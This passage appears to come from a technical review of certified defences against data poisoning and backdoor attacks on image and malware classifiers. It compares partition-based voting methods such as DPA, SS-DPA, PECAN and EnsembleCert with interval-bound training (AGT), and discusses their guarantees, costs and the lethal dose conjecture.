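Wang and Feizi assume the trigger condition. Their conclusion follows from it, but DPA provides no way to check whether the condition holds. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues are therefore right that a vote alone cannot certify full protection. However, their claim that partitioning methods cannot reason about backdoors is too strong, because a vote can rule out any effect of the poison on a triggered input.

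Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines a certified defence against backdoors for a test input that already carries the trigger, so the defence only has to prove the poisoning condition. RAB's guarantee also compares two models on the same triggered image. But a user who wants the triggered image to get the same label as the clean one needs the trigger condition too.

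The defender also has to compute the radius from the image that arrives. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the clean image had 620 votes for the leading class and 210 for the runner-up, which gave a radius of 205. If a trigger moves 80 of the leader's votes to the runner-up, even when all the models are clean, the count becomes 540 to 290 and the radius falls to 125. Certified accuracy measured on clean test images would not reflect this loss.

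The trigger condition is plausible for a small patch unrelated to what a clean model has learned, but less plausible when the attacker designs the trigger to fool clean models as well. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that some backdoors work like universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that cause errors on many different inputs without any poisoned training data. The AGT experiment on retinal scans also gives some reason for doubt, because very small test-time changes made its certificates useless even without poison, although a failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists.

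Wang and Feizi measured how often a simple backdoor works against DPA. They used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The attack added a black square to the centre of some training images and relabelled them as one chosen class. The table shows how often adding the same square to a test image then caused it to be assigned to that class.

| Trigger | Training images poisoned | Single model | DPA, 4 models | DPA, 16 models |
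|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

Most of this protection goes far beyond what the certificate guarantees. With 16 models, the largest possible radius is eight insertions or deletions, or four altered images. Wang and Feizi attribute the extra protection to "poisoning overfitting", meaning that a backdoor becomes harder to learn when the training set shrinks while the poisoned share stays the same. Each base model is trained on about one sixteenth of the poisoned images, which may be too few for it to learn a one-pixel trigger. The large square is easier to learn, and voting stopped helping against it once there were enough poisoned images.

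These figures come from one simple attack. An attacker who knew about the ensemble might choose a more effective trigger or distribute the poison better. The ensemble of 16 models also classified only 18% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 53% for the single model.

AGT can prove both conditions together, because its final interval pass allows for changes to the weights and the input at once. The defender can also specify which outputs are safe, so that the certificate only has to rule out dangerous errors. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues give the example of a driving system that can safely mistake a lane marking for a person, but not a person for a lane marking.

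### Adding a test-time certificate to each vote

DPA can also provide full backdoor protection if the defender adds a check for the trigger condition. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes how to do this with existing tools for certifying models against test-time attacks. Its first version appeared in January 2023, more than a year before the first AGT paper.

PECAN partitions the data and trains its base models as DPA does. For each input, it checks whether any trigger in a specified set, such as all changes to at most $s$ pixels, could change each base model's answer. If it proves that none can, it counts that model's vote as certified. Otherwise the certificate treats the model as abstaining, although its vote still counts towards the prediction.

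Suppose class $c$ wins the full vote. Let $N_c$ be its number of certified votes, $N_{c'}$ the number for a rival class $c'$, and $N_{\text{abs}}$ the number of models that abstain. The certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(N_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr) - N_{\text{abs}}}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

If the value inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate. (The paper subtracts only the certified votes of the runner-up in the full vote. The formula here checks every rival, because a third class may have more certified votes than the runner-up.)

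The proof assumes that the trigger can turn every abstaining model's vote to the rival. Each poisoned example can also change one certified vote, so with $r$ poisoned examples the leader keeps at least $N_c - r$ votes and the rival gets at most $N_{c'} + N_{\text{abs}} + r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which the leader still wins.

In the example with 1,000 models, suppose the test certifies 560 of the leader's 620 votes, 180 of the runner-up's 210 and 150 of the other 170. The remaining 110 models abstain. If the leader wins ties, the radius is

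$$\frac{560 - 180 - 110}{2} = 135,$$

compared with 205 for DPA without a trigger. Each uncertified vote for the leader costs as much as one poisoned example, because the attacker can take it from the leader and give it to the rival. An uncertified vote for the runner-up costs nothing, since the formula already counts it against the leader.

The guarantee also applies when the defender has only the poisoned dataset and the triggered input. PECAN then certifies that its prediction is the same as it would have been for the clean input after training on clean data, provided that the number of poisoned examples and the trigger are both within the assumed limits.

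Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip, their earlier randomised method, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the malware dataset EMBER. The trigger could change one feature of the test input. PECAN had higher certified accuracy on all three datasets and similar accuracy without an attack. Once the models were trained, it computed certificates in seconds, while BagFlip took hours. PECAN's threat model is also broader, because the attacker can insert, delete or arbitrarily alter training examples.

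In tests against two known attacks, PECAN reduced the average success rate of BadNets from 90.24% to 0.67% and that of XBA from 66.37% to 2.19%. XBA sets important features of harmless programs in the training data to chosen values, so that a malware detector learns to treat those values as a sign of safety. The attacker later gives malware the same values.

Those rates depend on how often PECAN abstained. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only on inputs with a radius large enough to cover the poisoned share of the data, and treated the rest as abstentions. Abstaining may be acceptable when a person can check the file, but for a driving system it could be almost as bad as a wrong answer.

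PECAN also needs base models that pass the test-time check. In the comparison with BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues trained the models with a method that makes them easier to certify. For image patches, they used a different type of network and a tool designed for patch attacks. With an ordinary training procedure, many base models may abstain.

### Triggers that do not fit a limit

Both AGT and PECAN need the defender to specify the possible triggers in advance, usually as a limit on how many features can change or by how much. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that such certificates do not cover semantic triggers, which are part of the scene's ordinary content, or many physical ones. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues mention a backdoor that makes a lane detection system fail when a traffic cone is in view. Adding a cone changes many pixels by large amounts, and a limit wide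 enough to allow this would also allow changes that should alter the prediction.

Even a small limit on test-time changes can allow some that alter the correct label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1, which can turn it into a 7. A certificate that the prediction stays 1 would then guarantee a mistake.

Voting on the triggered input avoids this problem, since the poisoning condition does not involve a clean version of the image. If enough DPA models agree about a photograph of a road with a cone in it, a limited amount of poison cannot have changed the ensemble's answer. AGT can provide the same guarantee by treating the photograph as an ordinary test input. Neither proof shows that a clean model would handle the cone correctly, though there may be no reason to expect it to fail if the attacker chose the cone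 only as a signal.

### One attack against many test inputs

Unlike a pointwise certificate, a collective certificate bounds how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change across the whole test set.

Suppose five base models vote on three inputs, and the answer to each is "yes" by three votes to two. Models 1, 2 and 3 vote "yes" on input A, models 1, 4 and 5 on input B, and models 2, 3 and 4 on input C. One inserted example could flip any one of these answers by changing a single "yes" vote, so pointwise certification covers none of them. But no model votes "yes" on all three inputs, so an example that affects only one model can flip at most two answers, and at least one must stay "yes".

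Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each base model records whether the attacker controls it, and the solver looks for the set of controlled models that changes the most predictions within the attacker's budget. The number of predictions left unchanged is the collective certificate. It describes the test set as a whole and does not identify which predictions are safe.

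In a test with 20 models and 10,000 inputs from Bank, a two-class dataset, pointwise certificates covered 9,599 predictions against one insertion or deletion, and the collective certificate covered 9,718. An attacker could therefore change at most 282 predictions, compared with the limit of 401 implied by the pointwise certificates.

The problem becomes too large to solve exactly on datasets with more classes. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test inputs into small groups, solved each group separately and added up the damage. The total is still a valid bound, because allowing a different attack for each group can only help the attacker. With one input per group, the bound is the same as the pointwise certificate.

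On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the grouped method raised the number of certified predictions from 8,221 to 8,694 when the attacker's budget was 5% of the number of models, and from 4,229 to 4,826 when it was 25%. The absolute gain was larger at the bigger budget, but the method removed a smaller share of the attacker's possible damage (10.3%, compared with 26.6% at the smaller budget). An attacker with more poison has more combinations to try and is more likely to find one that breaks most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

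AGT's certified accuracy is conservative in a similar way. After finding the parameter intervals, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues search for the worst weights separately for each test input, even though one training run produces only one set of weights. Certifying the test inputs together could give a tighter bound on overall accuracy for AGT as well.

### Budgets that count time

Temporal Aggregation, the method in which Wang and Feizi divide the data by period, measures the attacker's budget in time instead of examples.

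In the simplest arrangement, each base model trains on data from a different month. Suppose there are 60 models, and 40 vote for the leading class while 20 vote for the runner-up. If the leader wins ties, an attacker must change more than ten votes to overturn the result, so the prediction is safe against any attack confined to ten months, even if every record from those months is false. The attack could be recent or could have ended long before training. If the models trained on overlapping periods, one poisoned month would affect several votes and the certificate would cover fewer months.

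A slow attack that adds one false record each month reaches all 60 models, so the time-based certificate gives no protection against it. DPA with 1,000 parts and a radius of 205 would still cover those 60 insertions. The time-based certificate also needs dates that the attacker cannot forge, because an intruder who can backdate records could spread them over every month during a single day of access.

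## How much poison is certified, at what accuracy and cost

In the most direct comparison of the two approaches, voting gave stronger certificates than AGT. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues tested label flips on the ten MNIST digits, using AGT to train one small model on 32 principal components per image. They compared the results with curves from earlier papers for two other defences: SS-DPA, a voting method, with 3,000 base models, and the smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues. AGT could beat smoothing, but only when the attacker flipped few labels. The researchers report "no setting in which AGT outperforms DPA", their name for SS-DPA.

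Smoothing was easy to beat at small budgets on the ten-digit task because its accuracy was low even without an attack. According to Levine and Feizi, the smoothed classifier gets fewer than 60% of those images right with no attack, and it cannot certify a correct answer for most of them against 200 label flips. SS-DPA is 93.9% accurate without an attack and certifies half of the images against 645 flips, or 1.1% of the labels. Smoothing does much better with two classes. It was 94.5% accurate at distinguishing 1s from 7s, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier.

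AGT's advantage was speed. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues put the ensemble's training time at about 20 hours, or 0.4 minutes for each of 3,000 models, while AGT took a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's own timings for SS-DPA are lower, at 0.16 minutes per model, or about eight hours on one graphics processor plus the time to train the shared features once. Many models can also train in parallel. AGT was still thousands of times faster, since its three training steps took 1.6 seconds each. But training for longer would not give interval-based AGT better certificates, because its bounds widen with every extra step.

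### What the MNIST test leaves open

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the proof techniques, because the classifiers also differed. Each SS-DPA model was larger than the AGT model and trained under fewer restrictions. Its features came from a network that had learned to recognise rotated digits, and they probably describe the images better than the 32 principal components AGT used. Nobody reran SS-DPA on the principal components or AGT on the rotation features, so some of the gap may come from better features and larger models.

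The budgets differed too. AGT's bounds allow for a different set of false labels at each step, which is harder to certify against, but no published result shows how much of the gap this explains.

AGT is also poorly suited to ten-way classification because its intervals work badly with the usual multi-class loss. It did better on the two-class retinal scans, but that experiment had no voting baseline. The published comparison therefore covers only a task that suits voting.

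### Four kinds of cost

Only some of the resource requirements of a 3,000-model ensemble are 3,000 times those of a single model. The table compares each method with ordinary training of a single model. The last column describes an ensemble of $k$ models with narrower layers than usual.

| | AGT | DPA, $k$ full-size models | DPA, $k$ narrower models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | usually about 2× or less, but 9.6× in one test | about 1×, plus a fixed cost per model | less than 1× |
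| Storage | 3×, for each weight and its two bounds | $k$× | about 1× |
| Computation per prediction | 1×, or about 4× more for an interval certificate | $k$× | about 1× in theory, 5.7× measured for $k = 16$ |
| Training data per model | all of it | $1/k$ of it | $1/k$ of it |

Training computation barely grows with the number of models because each model trains on only its own part of the data. One model making 20 passes through 60,000 images processes 1.2 million images in total, as do 3,000 models each making 20 passes through 20 images. The extra time comes from starting each training run. Multiplying Levine and Feizi's times per model by the number of models gives about 75 minutes for DPA with 50 models on CIFAR-10 and five hours, four times as long, with 1,000.

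Storage and the computation needed for prediction grow with $k$, because the defender has to keep all $k$ models and run every one on each new input. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues therefore report that DPA needs 3,000 times as much storage as normal training on MNIST. That figure is too high for the SS-DPA ensemble used for their curve, because its models share one feature network. The defender stores that network once, along with 3,000 small classifiers, and passes each image through it only once.

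Plain DPA has no shared network, but Wang and Feizi found another way to reduce the computation it needs. A model that learns from a sixteenth of the data may not need to be as large as one that learns from all of it. In most networks, a layer's computation and number of weights grow with the square of its width, so they divided the width of every layer by $\sqrt{k}$. With 16 models, each layer is a quarter as wide, so each model needs about a sixteenth of the computation, and total storage should stay close to that of one full-size model.

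The timings were measured on the 1.28 million reduced ImageNet photographs, using a single graphics processor. The last column gives the time to classify 50,000 images.

| Models | Training time per model | Total training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 1.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 0.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
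| 7 | 0.4 hours | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 0.3 hours | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 0.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

The ensembles took less time to train than the single model because each base model was narrower and saw fewer images. Part of the difference arises because the single model was twice the standard width. A single network of standard width trained in 3.4 hours and was only 1.8 percentage points less accurate.

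Prediction took almost six times as long with 16 models, although in theory it should not have slowed down at all. Wang and Feizi explain that some parts of a network, such as the final layer that scores the 1,000 classes, shrink only in proportion to the width. In very narrow networks, those parts take up most of the prediction time. The slowdown should be smaller for tasks with fewer classes.

DPA also must put the images in each part in a fixed order before training. Sorting them pixel by pixel is slow for a large dataset. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel by a fixed random number, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With two such remainders per image, the chance that any two of the 1.28 million images share both values is about $10^{-17}$. The defender can then use these values to sort the images and also to assign them to parts.

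AGT avoids the computation of running many models, but its low overhead is measured against a training run chosen to suit its bounds. The four main AGT experiments used at most three passes through the data, while Wang and Feizi trained their networks for 20, on a schedule designed to replace the usual 100. The MNIST experiment used only three updates, with a step size at least 20 times larger than in the other AGT experiments. If a model needs thousands of updates, a defender can still run AGT with perhaps twice the usual computation, but the resulting bound may be too loose to guarantee anything.

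### Accuracy lost to small training sets

Each base model in DPA trains on only part of the data, and more computing power cannot make up for the missing data. This can quickly matter on the German traffic sign dataset, because it has 43 classes and only 39,209 training images. The table uses Levine and Feizi's results. The medians are numbers of insertions and deletions for DPA and label flips for SS-DPA.

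| Parts | Labelled images per part | DPA accuracy | DPA median | SS-DPA accuracy | SS-DPA median | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 196 | not reported | not reported | 96.3% | 99 | 100 |
| 400 | 98 | not reported | not reported | 95.8% | 176 | 200 |

When DPA split the data into 100 parts instead of 50, each model had about nine training images per class. Accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points, and the certificates shrank even though the largest possible radius had doubled. SS-DPA, whose models share features, lost little accuracy even at 400 parts, and its certificates were almost as large as possible up to 200 parts.

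The certified amount of poison is a small share of the training data. DPA's best median certificates cover 0.85% of the training set on MNIST, 0.05% on the traffic signs and 0.02% on CIFAR-10. For label flips, SS-DPA reached 1.1%, 0.45% and 0.8% on the same datasets. An attacker who controls 1% of a web-scraped photograph collection would far exceed the share that DPA certifies on CIFAR-10.

ImageNet is harder still. Wang and Feizi report accuracy both for the ensemble's single best guess and for its best 100 guesses out of the 1,000 classes:

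| Models | Accuracy of one model trained on its share | Accuracy of the ensemble | Correct class among 100 guesses | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 |
| 7 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 |
| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 |

Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and protected against at most one inserted image. Little of the loss came from the narrower layers. Halving the width of a network trained on all the data lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas using an ensemble of four half-width networks lowered it by 20.5.

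Wang and Feizi treat the 100-guess score as a stand-in for accuracy on an easier task, classifying into broad categories. The score fell by only 4 to 14 points, so they see potential for voting on large datasets with broad classes. The stand-in is imperfect because listing 100 candidates is different from picking the correct broad category. Training the models on broad categories from the start would test this directly.

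Their results also suggest a way to choose the number of parts, $k$, without training many ensembles. The ensemble was usually only somewhat more accurate than one of its members, especially when accuracy was high. A defender can therefore train single models on ever smaller fractions of the data to find how many examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy. Dividing the dataset's size by that number gives what Wang and Feizi call the data-to-complexity ratio, an estimate of the largest useful $k$. With a million examples and a model that needs 50,000, the estimate is 20 parts.

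The estimate can be much too cautious. It would have ruled out the 3,000-model ensemble on MNIST, which gave DPA's largest median certificate even though its models were right only half the time. The estimate seems better suited to tasks like ImageNet, where weak models make many of the same mistakes, than to tasks where the wrong votes are spread across many classes.

### The lethal dose conjecture

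These results raise the question of whether a better defence could certify much more poison, or whether hard tasks are simply easy to poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed an answer that depends on how much clean data a task requires. For an input $x$, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning algorithm can classify $x$ correctly with a given probability. Now take any algorithm and a training set of size $N$. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce the algorithm to guessing on $x$ by making, on average, at most

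$$C \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

insertions and deletions, where $C$ is a constant. If 50 clean examples are enough to learn a task, then a dataset of 60,000 can tolerate about 1,200 poisoned examples, multiplied by that constant. If the task needs 5,000 examples, the figure falls to 12.

Intuitively, if $N/n$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ contains one poisoned example on average. The learner then cannot rely on having enough clean data to learn the task.

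Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for some simplified tasks. One has $m$ inputs with unrelated labels, like names and numbers in a phone book. A learner can only memorise them, so it needs about $m$ random examples before it is likely to have seen a particular entry. In a dataset of size $N$, that entry appears about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who changes all those copies destroys the only evidence about it. The task tolerates about $N/m$ poisons, as the conjecture predicts.

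Another proof covers a task in which perfect features have sorted the inputs into one group per class, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. With $k$ classes this takes about $k$ labelled examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the dataset defeats any learner. SS-DPA works in similar conditions when its features are good, which helps to explain its large certificates. A further proof establishes the same relationship between examples needed and poison tolerated for classes whose examples form round, normally distributed clouds.

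Wang and colleagues' more general argument is about telling two possible sources of data apart. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any event. They proved that a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ examples to tell the sources apart, and that an attacker can make one source look exactly like the other by changing a share $\delta$ of the data on average. If $1/\delta$ examples are always enough, the conjecture's limit follows.

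A learner sometimes needs far more than $1/\delta$ samples. Suppose one coin lands heads 51% of the time and another 49%. For these coins $1/\delta$ is 50, but a learner needs about 4,000 tosses to identify the coin correctly nine times out of ten. An attacker has to alter about 1% of the tosses in a long series to hide the difference. That is 40 times the one in 4,000 that the conjecture predicts with $C = 1$. The ratio grows as the coins become more alike, so no fixed constant would correct it. The conjecture therefore appears to understate how much poison a defence can tolerate when labels are very noisy.

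It also assumes a powerful attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The learner must learn from the labels, which excludes one that always gives the same answer. The limit is separate for each input because some inputs are easier to learn than others. For example, a handwritten 1 usually takes fewer examples to learn than an 8.

The conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, because it focuses on single inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the poison needed for one test input may be incompatible with the poison needed for another. Certified accuracy is conservative for the same reason.

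The conjecture implies that DPA is close to optimal when its base models are data-efficient. Suppose DPA splits 60,000 training examples into 1,200 parts for the task that needs 50 examples. If 900 of the 1,200 models classify an input correctly and the other 300 choose the same wrong label, the certified radius is about 300, a quarter of $N/n$, so it grows in proportion to the conjectured limit. Under the conjecture, a better defence could improve that fraction but could not change how the certificate grows with the size of the dataset.

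Wang and colleagues achieved gains large enough to matter to a defender by improving the base models. They used different data augmentations, which expand a training set with altered copies of its examples, and doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs without reducing accuracy. Earlier improvements in counting the votes had added only a few percentage points of certified accuracy.

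The conjecture also implies that any defence much stronger than DPA must contain a more data-efficient way to learn. Wang and colleagues examined a nearest-neighbour defence that had been much more robust than DPA in its own evaluation. When they extracted a learning algorithm from it and used it for DPA's base models, DPA became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

The same limit applies to AGT when an attacker can insert and delete arbitrary examples. Tighter intervals could bring its certificates closer to the limit but not past it. The limit does not apply to attacks that only make small changes to features, where AGT can sometimes give useful bounds even if every record is affected. The limit also does not require a defence to split the data. A single model trained on all 60,000 examples might withstand as much poison as the 1,200 small models and be more accurate, but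 certifying its robustness would require sufficiently tight bounds.

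## Whether analysing each model removes the need for many partitions

When an attacker can flip labels but not alter images, researchers can now compute exactly how many flips some single models withstand. Comparing one of these models with an ensemble of models of the same kind shows whether splitting the data makes predictions safer or only makes them easier to certify.

SS-DPA, the voting method for label flips, certifies more flips as the number of base models grows, and Levine and Feizi trained up to 3,000 of them. They needed so many because the proof assumes that a single flipped label always changes a base model's vote. If an ensemble has three models and all of them vote for class A, SS-DPA certifies only one flip, because two flips might change two of the three votes.

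Now suppose that changing the three models' votes would take 4, 6 and 9 flips in their respective parts of the data. An attacker still has to change two votes, which takes at least 4 + 6 = 10 flips. The prediction is therefore safe against 9 flips instead of 1.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues developed this idea into a method called EnsembleCert in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. EnsembleCert replaces the proof without changing the ensemble or its predictions.

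### The cheapest way to overturn a vote

EnsembleCert starts from a table that lists, for every base model and every class, the number of label flips that would make that model vote for that class. Here is an invented example with five models and three classes.

| Model | Current vote | Flips to make it vote B | Flips to make it vote C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | A | 15 | 14 |
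| 4 | B | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | C | 3 | 0 |

Class A leads B by three votes to one. If A wins ties, B has to gain three votes on A to win. Moving a vote from A to B closes the gap by two. Moving a vote from A to C, or from C to B, closes it by one. The attack that needs the fewest flips moves model 1 to B with 8 flips and model 5 to B with 3, for a total of 11. Making C win would take 14 flips. The certified radius is therefore 10, compared with 1 under SS-DPA.

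The smallest successful attack targets model 5, even though that model did not vote for A. The defender therefore has to analyse every model, including those that voted for other classes.

Finding the plan that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a buyer picks items with different prices and values. Here the attacker picks at most one change per model, each change takes some number of flips, and together the changes must close the gap in votes. Checking every combination would take exponential time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead compute, for each rival class, the fewest flips needed to overtake the leader, even if a third class ends up with more votes than both. If a third class wins, the prediction has changed anyway, so the smallest number over all the rivals is still the right answer. The computation then grows only with the number of classes times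 the square of the number of models.

### An exact flip count for very wide networks

The harder task is to calculate how many training examples an attacker must poison to change each model's vote. AGT can provide lower bounds on this number, but they are often loose. Exact values are available for infinitely wide neural networks, because their training is mathematically much simpler.

An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each new input with the training examples. It uses a similarity score called the neural tangent kernel, which roughly measures how much training on one input would change the network's output on another. The score is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at the two inputs, averaged over random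 initial weights.

Let $Q_{ti}$ be the similarity between a test input $t$ and training example $i$, and let the labels $y_i$ be $-1$ or $+1$. The prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q_{ti},$$

where training chooses each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a limit $C$. A smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation, which stops the model from following individual labels too closely.

A flipped label affects this sum directly, but it can also change all the $\alpha_i$. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) handles both effects with a method called LabelCert. The method writes the conditions that the trained $\alpha_i$ must satisfy as constraints in a mixed-integer program, and a solver searches for the most damaging labels. The program needs three yes-or-no variables per labelled example, and the solving time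 can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

LabelCert therefore suits problems with few labels, such as classifying papers in a citation network. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, the best graph network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% against one false label, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations. Against four false labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify any individual prediction of any graph network, but a collective certificate guaranteed that any one attack would leave more than 40% of the predictions unchanged. The method could handle graphs only up to about this size.

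ScaLabelCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues built on LabelCert, avoids the mixed-integer program by making the regularisation strong enough that labels no longer affect the $\alpha_i$. The condition is

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \;\le\; 1,$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the similarity between two training examples. Under this condition, raising any $\alpha_i$ never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels are, so training can set every one of them to the limit $C$. The prediction is then just the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$. Each training label counts as a vote, weighted by how similar its example is to the test input.

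The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the score of the predicted class. Suppose seven training examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 16. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so it lowers the total by twice that amount. Flipping the labels that contribute 4 and 3 leaves a score of 2, so the prediction doesn't change. Flipping another label that contributes 3 lowers the score to −4, which changes the prediction. No other pair of flips lowers the score more than the first two, so the attacker needs three flips and the certified radius is 2.

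The calculation amounts to sorting a list, which is feasible even for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. It is also exact for a single model with more than two classes. EnsembleCert requires the minimum number of label changes that would switch a model's prediction to one particular class, which is hard to compute exactly when there are several classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore bound this number from above and below. The lower bound gives a valid certificate, and in their main experiments the two bounds were nearly equal.

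ScaLabelCert also works for wide networks trained on squared error, which correspond to kernel regression. The weight of each label depends only on the features, as in the linear models that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for smoothing, so the sorting argument holds for any regularisation strength $\lambda$. Kernel regression is instead limited by its need for the similarity between every pair of training examples, which amounts to 2.5 billion numbers for CIFAR-10 without partitions.

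### Ten parts against a thousand

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the pretrained features that Levine and Feizi had used for SS-DPA. With strongly regularised kernel regression, adding partitions reduced the median number of label flips certified:

| Dataset | Regularisation $\lambda$ | Few parts | Median | Many parts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 flips | 1,000 | 173 flips |
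| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 flips | 1,200 | 82 flips |

SS-DPA's formula can certify at most 5 flips for an ensemble of ten models, so almost all of the 219 comes from analysing the models. The upper and lower bounds nearly coincide, so the decline with more parts reflects a real loss of robustness, not a looser proof.

With the SVMs, by contrast, the median on CIFAR-10 and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 stayed roughly constant as the number of parts grew, until each part was so small that one flip could change its model. From that point on, EnsembleCert and SS-DPA gave the same certificates. On all ten MNIST digits, the SVMs' median fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

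A single SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 did better than ensembles of SVMs. It kept non-trivial certified accuracy against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified nothing beyond 500 flips, the most that 1,000 votes allow. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model still had close to 80% certified accuracy at the budget where the best ensemble of such models, which split the data into ten parts, had dropped to zero. Smoothed linear classifiers also did better alone than in an ensemble.

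An arithmetic example helps explain why splitting can hurt. In it, 1,000 labels carry equal weight and all support the same answer, and ties go to that answer.

| Parts | Labels per part | Flips to change one model | Models to change | Flips to overturn the vote | Radius under SS-DPA | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 501 | 1 | 501 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 6 | 306 | 5 | 305 |
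| 100 | 10 | 6 | 51 | 306 | 50 | 305 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 501 | 501 | 500 | 500 |

With 10 or 100 parts, the attacker needs to control just over half the labels in just over half the parts, just as a party can win an election by narrowly carrying most of the districts. The labels in the remaining parts add no protection. SS-DPA's radius still rises steadily with the number of parts, because its assumption about single flips becomes more accurate.

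At the bottom of the table, each part holds one label, and the vote is again a count of all the labels. Levine and Feizi's most extreme test, on the digits 1 and 7, worked this way and certified 45.8% of the training labels. Heavy partitioning did no harm there because the ensemble was in effect a single model. Real labels carry unequal weights and often disagree, so the numbers in the table are not predictions.

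Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong certificates do not require very large ensembles, and their results support this when the type of base model stays the same. But Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA ensembles, which used different base models on the same features, reached medians of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 645 on MNIST with 3,000, both higher than the medians for kernel regression with few parts. Unlike Levine and Feizi, Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified inputs only, which can only raise their figures. A defender who switches from 1,000 ordinary base models to ten strongly regularised regression models would do much less training but lose some certified robustness.

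### When more partitions help

The advantage of few partitions disappears when the regularisation is weak. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.01$, the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. On MNIST, more partitions also helped at low $\lambda$ and hurt at high $\lambda$.

A weakly regularised model follows its training labels closely, so a few false labels can change its answer even if it has thousands of others. SS-DPA's assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote is then nearly correct. Analysing each model therefore gains little, and the defender can raise the certificate only by adding votes.

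The best number of partitions therefore depends on how much regularisation a task can tolerate without losing accuracy. For the SVMs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues cross-validated on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy remained competitive when $C$ was small enough for ScaLabelCert. The features in that test already separate the ten classes well, since SS-DPA's small classifiers did well on them with only about 50 labels each. On features that separate the classes less clearly, a model may have to fit its labels more closely to be accurate, and many partitions could again be better.

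EnsembleCert also runs faster on small ensembles. With the SVMs on CIFAR-10, it took an average of about 5 seconds per test image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. At those rates, certifying 10,000 images would take about 14 hours with 50 parts and almost two weeks with 500. SS-DPA, by contrast, only has to count votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that much of their computation could run in parallel, and they recommend a low to medium number of parts when the base models are robust.

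### AGT alone and inside an ensemble

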